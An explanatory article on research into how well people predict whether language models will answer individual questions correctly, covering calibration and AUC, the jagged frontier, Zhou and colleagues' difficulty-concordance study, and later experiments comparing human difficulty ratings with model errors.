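# Human forecasts of which tasks language models will get right

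## What it means to forecast a single answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give a fluent answer to almost any question, and their wrong answers often read as well as their right ones. Each time people use a model, they therefore predict whether it can be trusted with the question or whether it is safer to work out the answer themselves, though most don't notice they are doing so. Since 2023, researchers have asked people to state these predictions in words or numbers and compared them with what the model did.

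The basic unit of this research is the item-level forecast, which is a person's stated probability that a model will get one item right. An item is a question or task that can be marked right or wrong, such as a sum, an exam question or a coding task where the code has to pass tests.

### Why an average score does not supply one

Developers usually describe a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model scores 80%, a user with no other information could reasonably forecast an 80% chance that it will answer a particular question correctly. But she would have to make the same forecast for every question, because the score describes the set as a whole and doesn't show which questions the model gets right.

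When people choose which questions to give a language model, its performance depends on the accuracy of their beliefs about it as well as on its abilities. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the usual benchmark score as a weighted sum, in which the tester fixes the weight p(x) of each question x in advance. In everyday use, the weights depend on the model, because users send it the questions they expect it to answer well. For example, a user might delegate question x whenever the belief b(x|f), the user's probability that model f answers x correctly, exceeds some threshold.

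A stronger model can do worse under such a rule. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who judges the weaker model correctly gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees the stronger model succeed, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model gets right everything another does, some pattern of human choices makes the stronger model do worse, leaving aside models that get everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows that this can happen, but experiments are needed to find out whether people actually choose so badly.

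*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged frontier". Models fail at some tasks that people find easy, such as basic mathematics for some models of the time, and succeed at some that people find hard. In the paper's experiment with 758 management consultants, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities.

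The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line and supposes that the AI model has the correct answer at scattered points and must interpolate between them. For a task between two neighboring points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). The error is zero at the points themselves and greatest midway between them.

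Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If the walker tolerates nothing above 6 metres and cannot see the spans, she should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is within her limit. If she can see them, she can use the short ones and still get some benefit from the bridge. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why models can fail surprisingly even as their average scores keep rising.

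This is theory, without data on real users. The gap between 5 and 6.8 also depends on a benchmark that counts every span once, whatever its length. A tester who sampled the tasks users bring would get 6.8, but a user still couldn't tell from that single number which tasks the model would get right.

### Before an answer, after another answer, after the answer itself

People judge a model's reliability on an item at three different moments, with different information at each.

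Before the model has answered anything, a person has only the question and a general impression of what such systems can do. The natural guide is how hard the question seems to that person. Researchers call the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for models "human projection".

Often, though, the person has already seen the model answer another question. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, participants state how likely a model is to answer question x correctly, see its response to a different question x′, and then may revise their forecast. The first forecast is the prior belief and the revised one is the posterior belief, b(x|x′, f). The difference between them measures how much the participant inferred about x from the response to x′. The paper calls the rule people use to revise their forecasts the human generalization function. For example, someone who sees a model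 solve a college physics problem may raise her forecast for elementary mathematics and leave her forecast for Japanese literature unchanged.

The last moment comes when the answer to the item itself is on the screen. The person now has to check the answer and decide whether to accept it. Accepting a wrong answer is a supervision error.

Predicting whether a model will answer correctly, spotting errors in its answer, and generalizing from its past successes are different skills, and a person may have one without the others. A historian may have no idea whether a model will get the date of a minor battle right, yet recognize a wrong date immediately. A user who speaks no Hungarian may have learned from experience that a certain model translates Hungarian poorly, but be unable to tell which of two translations is the bad one. Generalizing from a model's successes requires a sense of which questions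 are similar *for the model*. So an experiment that shows people the answer cannot measure how well they decide what to delegate, and an experiment on delegation provides little evidence about how many errors they would catch afterwards.

A forecast matters more when the answer is hard to check. If checking is quick and reliable, a bad forecast wastes only a minute. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, or is beyond the user's competence, the user has to rely almost entirely on the forecast. Gans's model includes a parameter for this, a tolerance for error that falls as the stakes rise or mistakes become harder to detect.

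### How to score a forecast

Researchers judge a set of forecasts on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match actual success rates. For example, if a person gives some items an 80% chance, the model should get 80% of them right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to items the model gets right than to items it gets wrong.

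The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the ROC curve). The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of right answers that the forecaster rated above the threshold against the share of wrong answers rated above it. The AUC equals the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

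The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 items right. Forecaster A says 80% for every item. Forecaster B says 90% for eight items, of which the model gets 7 right, and 60% for the other two, of which it gets 1 right. Forecaster C is underconfident but perfectly separates the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong, saying 55% for each of the eight right items and 30% for each of the two wrong ones. All three delegate to the model any item they rate above 70%.

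| Forecaster | Brier score | AUC | Items delegated | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.50 | 10 | 80% |
| B | 0.14 | 0.69 | 8 | 87.5% |
| C | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0 | none delegated |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like a forecaster who has read only the benchmark score. B is slightly overconfident in both groups (90% against an actual 87.5%, and 60% against 50%) but still gets the better Brier score. Starting from A's 0.16, B's miscalibration adds 0.0025 and sorting the items subtracts 0.0225, which leaves 0.14. In practice, the model makes errors at a lower rate on the items B delegates, but B has to do two items by hand, one of which the model would have got right.

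C ranks the items better than any other forecaster but delegates none of them. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't reflect that C gives only 55% to items the model gets right every time. *The index of prediction accuracy*, a paper on medical risk models, makes the related criticism that the AUC compares pairs of patients, while doctors counsel one patient at a time. Similarly, a user of a language model has one question and must decide whether to ask it, rather than choose between a question the model will get right and one it will get wrong. The level of the forecast matters for that decision as well as the order.

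Ten items are also far too few for such differences to mean much. If one of the model's two errors moved from B's 60% group to the 90% group, B's Brier score would rise to 0.20, worse than A's. Experiments need hundreds or thousands of judgements.

Forecasts in real data can also show discrimination without good calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives a clear example in which language models are the forecasters. Researchers prompted models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most sorted the tasks better than chance. The researchers left out models that reason at length before responding, or switched the reasoning off, because such a model could solve the task in its hidden working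 and then report a "forecast" of a finished answer. Studies of people have a milder form of this problem, because participants who work out an easy sum before rating it are doing a different task from those who rate it on sight.

### An early game

In Nicholas Carlini's web game *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), the player reads a question and enters a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the first released version of GPT-4 answers it correctly. One of the 28 questions asks for the capital of France. Others involve integration by parts, a restaurant bill, the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, and Wordle.

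Carlini, a computer security researcher, scores players by log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the player gave to what happened. It works like the Brier score but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A player who answers 50% to every question gets a penalty of 0.69 on each. The penalty for being certain and wrong is 6.908, about ten times as large, whereas under the Brier score it would be only four times as large.

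By this measure the players did badly. The table on Carlini's results page lists other players' average loss on each question, and on 26 of the 28 it is above 0.69, the loss from leaving the setting at 50%. The exceptions are the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56). The average across all 28 is about 1.4, twice the 50% baseline. The highest average loss was 2.39, on the question listed as "ASCII hello".

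Those averages show that many players were far too sure of themselves, but they don't show that most players expected the wrong outcome. A loss of 2.39 would result if 35% of players were certain and wrong while the other 65% were certain and right. Carlini tells overconfident players that they would have scored better with the same accuracy and less confidence.

The game is weak evidence about people in general, because its players found the site and chose to play, so they are unlikely to represent the public. The questions were probably unusual too. Carlini invites visitors to send in more that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses", and if he chose his own 28 for the same reason, players would score worse on them than on ordinary requests. He also warns on the page that it dates from August 2023 and that current models probably behave very differently. The game is best read as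 a record of how people interested in the subject misjudged one model in its first months.

A year later, Carlini (2024) put up a similar page, *You should forecast the future of AI*, with about 30 questions on what AI systems will be able to do in the coming years. Its players will keep getting results until 2030. By contrast, forecasts about an existing model's answer to a given question can be scored within seconds, so researchers have been able to collect thousands of them.

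## Perceived difficulty and the errors of 32 language models

A person who judges a question by how hard it looks will forecast well only if models fail mostly on questions that look hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true of 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The newer models in the study got more questions right, which may seem at odds with the title.

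### The models and the questions

Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT family, from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Another ten are LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve are BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of improving such models. Developers "scale up" a model by giving it more parameters (the numbers it learns in training), more text and more computation. They "shape up" a model by training it further to follow instructions, often with people rating its answers. "Raw" models haven't had this further training, and they often respond to a question with text that isn't an answer. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models come in raw and shaped-up versions with the same initial training, so Zhou and colleagues could separate the effects of scaling up and shaping up.

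All the models answered questions from five benchmarks. The last column of the table gives an example question from each, with the percentage of people that participants would expect to get it wrong.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | What stands in for difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe", for "fee" (18%) |
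| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto (92%) |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37%) |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat a text | 730 | Length of input and output, and the number of character changes between them | Extract the domain from an email address (39%) |

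The authors gave each model every item in 15 phrasings, taken from or modeled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and websites. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the authors wrote simple rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no answer). They ran every model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its responses. Many chatbots don't run this way, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer.

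### From carries to a percentage

Perceived difficulty is the percentage in the last column. Zhou and colleagues obtained it from an online survey, S1, in which paid participants attempted some of the items and judged how hard they were. Most participants were not experts in any of the subjects.

The researchers then looked for a feature of the items that would predict these judgements, so that they could score items nobody had rated. Sums are harder for people when they have more digits or more carries, and anagrams are harder when the word is longer, less common or more thoroughly shuffled. For each benchmark, the researchers kept the measure that correlated best with the participants' expectations and fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to convert it into a percentage. Only the science questions needed no such measure, because people had already rated the difficulty of all of them.

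The paper's three examples for addition are enough to recover the curve for that benchmark. A sum with one carry scores 35.25, a sum with three scores 65.04, and a sum with nine scores 98.67. All three values fit the formula

log-odds of failure = 0.614 × (number of carries) − 1.22

where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). By this formula a sum with two carries scores about 50, and a sum with none scores about 23. The addition axis in a plot by Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, begins at 22.8, which agrees. Moros-Daval is one of the authors of the *Nature* study.

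An "easy" item on this scale isn't always what a user would call easy. The sum 1 + 1 scores 23 because it has no carries, as if people expected nearly a quarter of the population to get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that the percentages come from a fitted curve and should be interpreted with caution, especially when the differences are small. Conversely, geography questions can score high even when the place is famous, as with the question about Toronto, which scores 92. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high values to their mostly non-expert participants and to the many questions that the general population can't answer. A chemist would rate the chemistry questions lower, and chemists are also the people most likely to ask a model such questions.

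Participants in S1 judged how hard the items were for people, but did not forecast which ones a language model would get right. The study therefore shows how accurate such forecasts would be if people based them on how hard the items seem for humans, but not whether people do forecast this way.

### A step or a slope

Zhou and colleagues call the match between a model's errors and perceived difficulty "difficulty concordance". It is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. A plot of the share of right answers against difficulty then falls in a single step, and a more gradual fall means lower concordance.

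This differs from correlation. Suppose two models each answer 100 items, 20 in each of five difficulty bands, and each gets 60 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest band | 100% | 90% |
| Second band | 100% | 75% |
| Third band | 100% | 60% |
| Fourth band | 0% | 45% |
| Hardest band | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Rank correlation with difficulty, across bands | −0.87 | −1.00 |
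| AUC of difficulty as a forecast | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty concordance | 100 | 74 |

Model B has the perfect correlation because its score falls from each band to the next. Model A's correlation is weaker because its score drops only once, between the third and fourth bands. But Model A is much more useful to someone deciding what to delegate. Once she knows where its ability ends, she can delegate everything below that point, do the rest herself, and never receive a wrong answer. With Model B, one answer in ten is wrong even if she delegates only the easiest items. The AUC reflects this difference, but the correlation across bands does not.

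The formula for concordance comes from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), where the quantity is called "generality". The measure was meant to distinguish a system that can do all simple things from one that can do a few hard things. In one example, two systems have the same average score of 0.625. One is consistently good on easy items, but its scores drop sharply on harder ones. The other is equally inconsistent at every difficulty level because it fails every item in one of four subjects.

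To calculate generality, let ψ(h) be the share of items of difficulty h that the model gets right. The area under this curve is the model's capability, Ψ. The integral of h·ψ(h) is M, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard items. The spread is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. When the curve only ever falls, the spread has a simple meaning. It is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the model starts to fail, if we imagine that this point varies from one subject to another. For a perfect step the point never varies, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Zhou and colleagues convert generality g to 100·g/(g + 1), which runs from 0 to 100.

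Both invented models have a capability of 0.6 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. For Model A, M is 0.18, so 2M equals Ψ², the spread is zero and the concordance is 100. For Model B, M is 0.24, which gives a spread of 0.35, a generality of 2.9 and a concordance of 74. Model B's concordance would change if difficulty were measured in other units, so the figures are only meaningful when compared with others on the same scale.

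### Errors at the easy end

How hard a question seems is, on average, a fairly good guide to whether a model will get it right, even for someone who knows nothing about the model. For all the models, the share of right answers falls as perceived difficulty rises. Zhou and colleagues rank the items of each benchmark by difficulty, divide them into 30 equal groups and correlate the groups' difficulty with their share of right answers. The correlations are high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But a model can have a high correlation and still make many errors in the easiest group, as Model B does.

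The 32 models made errors on easy tasks. The GPT models failed on easy anagrams, the LLaMA models on easy science questions, and both families on easy geography questions and text edits. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, after a correction for guessing on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

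A cautious user, who gives the model only questions that look easy, would have gained little from switching to GPT-4, because most of its improvement was on questions that look hard. A user who also gave it harder questions would have gained more, but she would have received wrong answers at every level of difficulty. Neither user could have found a range of difficulty where she didn't need to check the answers.

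The one exception is GPT-4 on the science questions, where it was almost perfect from the lowest difficulty up to the middle of the range. The easier science questions come from OpenBookQA, a 2018 collection, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data. Zhou and colleagues made the addition, anagram and geography items themselves, as well as some of the text edits. GPT-4 may also have known basic science well, and the paper's results don't show which explanation is right.

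Some of the errors depend on the phrasing. Each point on the paper's curves is an average over 15 phrasings, so one or two phrasings that fail on an easy item can lower it. The authors looked for phrasings that would make a model dependable on easy items. Shaped-up models' answers varied less across phrasings than raw models' did, but some variation remained at all levels of difficulty. Some phrasings also produced fewer errors than average on hard items and more on easy ones. A user who sees such a phrasing succeed on a hard question might then adopt it for easy questions, where it does worse than average.

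Zhou and colleagues also report that shaped-up models have lower concordance than raw ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because the formula gives high values to models that fail at nearly everything. A model that gets a random 5% of items right, whatever their difficulty, has a capability of 0.05 and a spread of √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22, so its concordance is 82. That is higher than Model B's 74, although difficulty doesn't help predict which items this model gets right. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a normalized version that is 1 for a perfect step and 0 for any model whose successes are unrelated to difficulty, but the *Nature* paper's indicator uses the plain version. Raw models were right less often, so some of their advantage in concordance may come from the formula, and the published averages don't show how much. The errors on easy items are visible in the curves themselves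 and don't depend on this formula.

People may also do poorly by this standard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty. The average person scored 0.31 on the normalized measure, far from a perfect step, and 13% did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones. The comparison is loose, because the difficulty came from the structure of the mazes instead of from anyone's expectations, and 23 items per person is few. Still, it suggests that having a range with no errors at all is a demanding test that many people would fail too.

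The authors suspect that the errors result from what developers were aiming for. Larger sets of training text contain more difficult material, which may crowd out simpler examples. Benchmarks count correct answers and give no extra credit for getting all the easy ones right. People whose feedback shapes a model have usually marked down answers that hedge. The paper doesn't test these explanations.

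### In what sense less reliable

Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and allow for. "Reliable" usually means something closer to "often right", and much of the disagreement over the paper comes from this difference.

The paper gives an example from arithmetic. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people may start using them as calculators. Then a model gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, though it might have got "3913 + 92 =" right. The paper doesn't name the model. The sum has two carries and a perceived difficulty of about 50, the middle of the paper's scale. Most users would still call it easy and be surprised by the error.

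Suppose the early model gets 5% of sums right and the later one 90%. Someone who knows this gives the early model no sums, so she receives no wrong answers from it. She gives the later model a thousand sums and receives nine hundred right answers and a hundred wrong ones. By the paper's definition, the early model is more reliable because she knew what to expect from it. Most people would still prefer the later one, at least where wrong answers are easy to find. The stronger model in the example from Vafa and colleagues causes harm in the same way, because it is good enough that people give it questions it can't answer.

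In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, co-author Wout Schellaert calls the models "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view", which is more careful than the paper's title. The case for that wording also depends on two other results in the paper. Shaped-up models gave wrong answers where raw ones had given no answer, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Scattered mistakes would do less damage if models refused hard questions or if checkers caught the errors.

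Moros-Daval has since begun studying refusals. She wants a "safe operating area" of simple questions in which the model either answers correctly or replies that it doesn't know. She estimates the model's confidence in each answer and has it decline when that confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Other researchers had tried such thresholds but looked only at overall accuracy, whereas she also considers whether people find the declined questions easy.

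Four Spanish academics commented on the study the day it came out, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). None of them disputed the measurements. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous and listed the non-expert participants and the missing newer models as limitations. He also said that models may have seen the answers in training, a problem for benchmarks generally. Such exposure would make models look better than they are, so it can't explain their errors on easy items.

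Andreas Kaltenbrunner, at the same university, objected to the choice of tasks. He said that anagrams, sums and geography questions are particularly hard for language models, and he doubts that many people use models for them. Anagrams are hard because models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so spelling is less directly available to them than to human readers. His objection applies to three of the five benchmarks. It is weaker for the text edits, which Zhou and colleagues chose to resemble common uses such as reformatting data, changing a schedule or sorting a list of drugs. The GPT and LLaMA models also made errors on the easy text edits.

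A model's average on this benchmark is also a poor guide to how it would do on everyday sums, because many of the items are long additions that few people ask a chatbot to do. The authors drew the lengths of the numbers evenly from 1 to 100 digits, then removed many of the longest pairs. By a rough calculation, about half the remaining sums still have eight or more carries, which gives them a perceived difficulty above 97. The results for the easiest groups of items are more relevant to users, but they rest on a small part of the benchmark.

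The most serious limitation is the age of the models, the newest of which date from 2023. Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use external tools, such as a calculator, and systems that reason at length before they answer. Either feature could remove many of the errors in arithmetic. Kaltenbrunner thought the study's biggest limitation was perhaps the omission of o1, a model trained to work through a chain of reasoning before answering, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built in much the same way as the models in the study. When he tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, he found that it did much better on those that GPT-4 had failed.

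Zhou and colleagues posted their own examples from o1-preview and three other recent models. In one, o1-preview unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but then turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The formula for anagrams, recovered in the same way as the one for sums, gives the long word a perceived difficulty of 99 and the short one 32. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and Haya Coll's test was also informal. A few chosen questions can show that a model still makes such errors, but not how often it makes them.

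## Whether human difficulty predicts the errors of newer models

In the *Nature* study, perceived difficulty was almost always strongly correlated with how often models got items wrong. An experiment by the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, in *Human Learning about AI* (2025), seems to contradict this. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren, and found no correlation between the share of people who fail a question and the model's success on it. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT 3.5, was one of the 32 models in the *Nature* study.

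### How both results can be true

Dreyfuss and Raux compared single questions, while the *Nature* paper compared averages over 30 groups of items. A hypothetical model that answers 100 items at five levels of difficulty shows how much this difference matters.

| Perceived difficulty | Items | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 50 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
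| 70 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Across the five groups, the correlation between difficulty and the share of right answers is −1.00. Across the 100 individual items, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, it is only −0.29. The group averages don't show the four easiest items that the model failed or the eight hardest that it solved. The item-level correlation can't reach −1.00 here because each score is either 0 or 1. Even a model that solved every item up to difficulty 50 and none beyond it would have a correlation of −0.87.

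A narrower range of difficulty weakens the correlation further. If the test contained only the 60 items with difficulties from 30 to 70, the item-level correlation would be −0.17. With so few items, a correlation at least that strong occurs by chance about one time in five, so a researcher could reasonably report finding no correlation.

The real experiments also differ in how much they average and in the range of difficulty they cover. The groups in the *Nature* study held between about 24 items (text edits) and 105 (addition), each in 15 phrasings, so averaging smoothed out much of the variation between items. Their difficulty ranged from sums with no carries to sums of 100-digit numbers. TIMSS questions cover a narrower range because they are written for children in their fourth and eighth years of school and must be short enough to finish in a test.

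The item-level analysis is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to delegate a single question. In the invented example, difficulty predicts errors with an AUC of 0.67, which is useful but much less impressive than a correlation of −1.00 suggests. But people ask chatbots about everything from spelling to graduate physics, so a null result on school mathematics probably understates how well difficulty predicts errors across the questions they ask.

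The experiments also measured different kinds of difficulty. TIMSS difficulty is based on people's failures, which depend partly on what a school has taught and on which wrong answers are tempting. Difficulty in the *Nature* study is based on people's expectations, which the researchers estimated from the size of the task for sums, anagrams and text edits. Size can make a task harder for both people and models. If a model gets each digit of a sum right 99% of the time, it gets a two-digit answer right 98% of the time and a fifty-digit answer right only about 60% of the time. A correlation based on size could therefore be strong even if models and people found quite different kinds of question hard. The two experiments also used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much of their disagreement comes from the different measures of difficulty.

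### Chosen examples from four later models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted examples from four later models, which they call anecdotal. The models are o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. For each model, they show two pairs of questions in which it solves a very hard question but fails a much easier one of the same type. For instance, o1-mini completed a complicated text edit but failed a simpler one whose answer was the date 17-07-2004. Llama 3.1 and o1-preview both failed to unscramble "yummy".

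Such pairs are easy to find in any model whose errors aren't confined to the hardest items. The invented model above has 32 at the extremes alone, since each of its eight successes at difficulty 90 can be paired with each of its four failures at difficulty 10. The examples therefore can't show whether human difficulty had become a better or worse guide to errors in general.

The same document contains examples of models attempting the hardest 1% of items instead of declining to answer. The two o1 models often spent 50 to 140 seconds on such a question before answering incorrectly, so a long wait was not a sign that the answer would be right.

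### People and models answering the same questions

For their 2026 paper *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models the same questions about everyday situations, with two possible answers to each. In one question, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models do well on this, but both often get it wrong if the soup is on the table instead, where the expected answer is "colder". Both do better when the question gives the outcome (the soup gets colder) and asks where the soup was.

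The small open model gemma-4-12b best matched the pattern of human errors. The questions fall into 11 categories, each with two ways of asking. Across the 22 resulting averages, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan describe the item-by-item agreement within categories as only moderate. As in the invented example, the gap probably comes both from averaging and from the narrower range of difficulty within a category.

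Gemma-4-12b's answers resembled people's more than those of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did, but it got only 61% right, compared with 71% for people, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. So people's own mistakes may be a poorer guide to the errors of the more accurate models, which they have most reason to use.

This calls for caution because a model that is right 90% of the time makes few errors, which limits how closely they can resemble anyone's. Two models are also a small basis for a trend. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions, which ask which answer is more *likely*, are somewhat ambiguous. Someone who imagines the soup warming in a hot kitchen is arguably misreading the question rather than reasoning badly about it.

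In a second experiment, 70 people retried some of the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes and even gave reasons for them, so the errors were not just carelessness. The correlation in accuracy between the two attempts was 0.60, which is high enough to show that some items are consistently hard for people. But people's answers also varied, which limits how well human accuracy could match a model's on single items.

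Participants answered the questions themselves and did not predict the models' answers. Someone deciding whether to delegate might not know that people often fail the soup question. Knowing which questions people often fail is therefore a more informative starting point than most users have.

### Experts' ratings of experiments nobody had told the models about

Researchers led by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, tested whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments (*SciPredict*; Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). They had specialists turn papers published after March 31, 2025 into 405 questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question describes the setup and the measurements and asks what the researchers found. The models had no web search, and the papers were too recent to be in their training data. The study also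 asked experts for ratings as well as answers.

A separate group of experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered the same questions, with one expert per question. They also rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. The 15 models, all from 2024 and 2025, rated the questions on the same two scales. The experts got about 20% of the questions right, and the models got between 14% and 26%.

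The table shows accuracy at each rating level for the experts and for Claude Opus 4.5, without the extra background information supplied in another condition. The AUCs are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages and the number of questions at each level.

| Whose answers, and whose rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by their own feasibility rating | 3% | 6% | 12% | 27% | 76% | 0.83 |
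| Opus 4.5, by the experts' feasibility rating | 12% | 19% | 15% | 27% | 48% | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.5, by its own feasibility rating | 5% | 21% | – | 28% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Experts, by their own difficulty rating | 30% | 34% | 26% | 13% | 9% | 0.65 |
| Opus 4.5, by the experts' difficulty rating | 20% | 27% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 0.57 |
| Opus 4.5, by its own difficulty rating | – | 9% | 26% | 27% | 12% | 0.54 |

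The experts' feasibility ratings predict Opus 4.5's errors better than its own ratings, which are barely better than guessing. Other models' accuracy rises similarly between the experts' lowest and highest feasibility ratings, for example from 13% to 39% for OpenAI's o3 and from 9% to 35% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models' own confidence often did not predict their accuracy. Qwen 3 235B gave its highest confidence rating to about 312 of the 405 questions and got 17% of those right, the same as its average on the whole set.

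Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models' performance varies as expected with experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility. The evidence for difficulty is thin, at least for Opus 4.5, because its accuracy is about the same at the second and third difficulty levels and the first level has only 10 questions. The ratings also predict the experts' own accuracy much better than the model's. Experts' forecasts of which questions they can answer have an AUC of 0.83 for their own answers, but only 0.64 for Opus 4.5's.

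Feasibility may transfer better than difficulty because it depends on what is already in the literature. For one question, an expert had to give a ratio that physicists measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The expert recalled that an earlier run of the same project had found about 0.4, gave that as the answer, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40, so the answer was right. A model trained on physics papers could use the same earlier result. How hard a question feels may depend more on the expert's own skills and memory. Sehwag and colleagues did not test this explanation.

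Part of the feasibility result comes from the format of the questions. Experts rated the feasibility of numerical questions at 2.4 on average, compared with about 3.0 for multiple-choice and free-form questions. Opus 4.5 got 14% of the numerical questions right and 34% of the multiple-choice ones. A user who knew nothing about the science could therefore have predicted some of the differences in accuracy by checking whether a question asked for a number.

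Guessing limits how accurate any forecast could be here, because no rating can predict which of a model's guesses will succeed. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, and the experts got 27% of them right, which is about what chance would give if each has one correct option. The AUC, 0.64 here, might be higher on questions where success depended more on knowledge.

The experts rated how difficult the questions were for themselves after working on them, and were not asked to forecast what a model would do. A user who looks at a question for a few seconds has less information to judge it by. Experts were also matched to questions more loosely than the description suggests, since the published list of their fields includes zoology for optics and particle physics questions.

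### Replacing one difficulty score with a profile

All of these measures reduce an item to a single number, such as the share of people who fail it, so two items can have the same number for different reasons. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that describes an item by the demands it makes. Four of the six researchers who wrote the *Nature* study later worked on this method.

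The method has 18 scales, each with a written rubric and examples for every level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Five cover areas of knowledge, and eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding what other people think. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. People might find the two questions equally hard, while a model strong in one ability and weak in the other would get only one right.

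The two remaining scales describe features that make an item harder or easier without changing the reasoning it requires:

- "Atypicality" is how unusual the item is. A model may solve a famous riddle because it has memorized the answer, however hard the riddle is for people.
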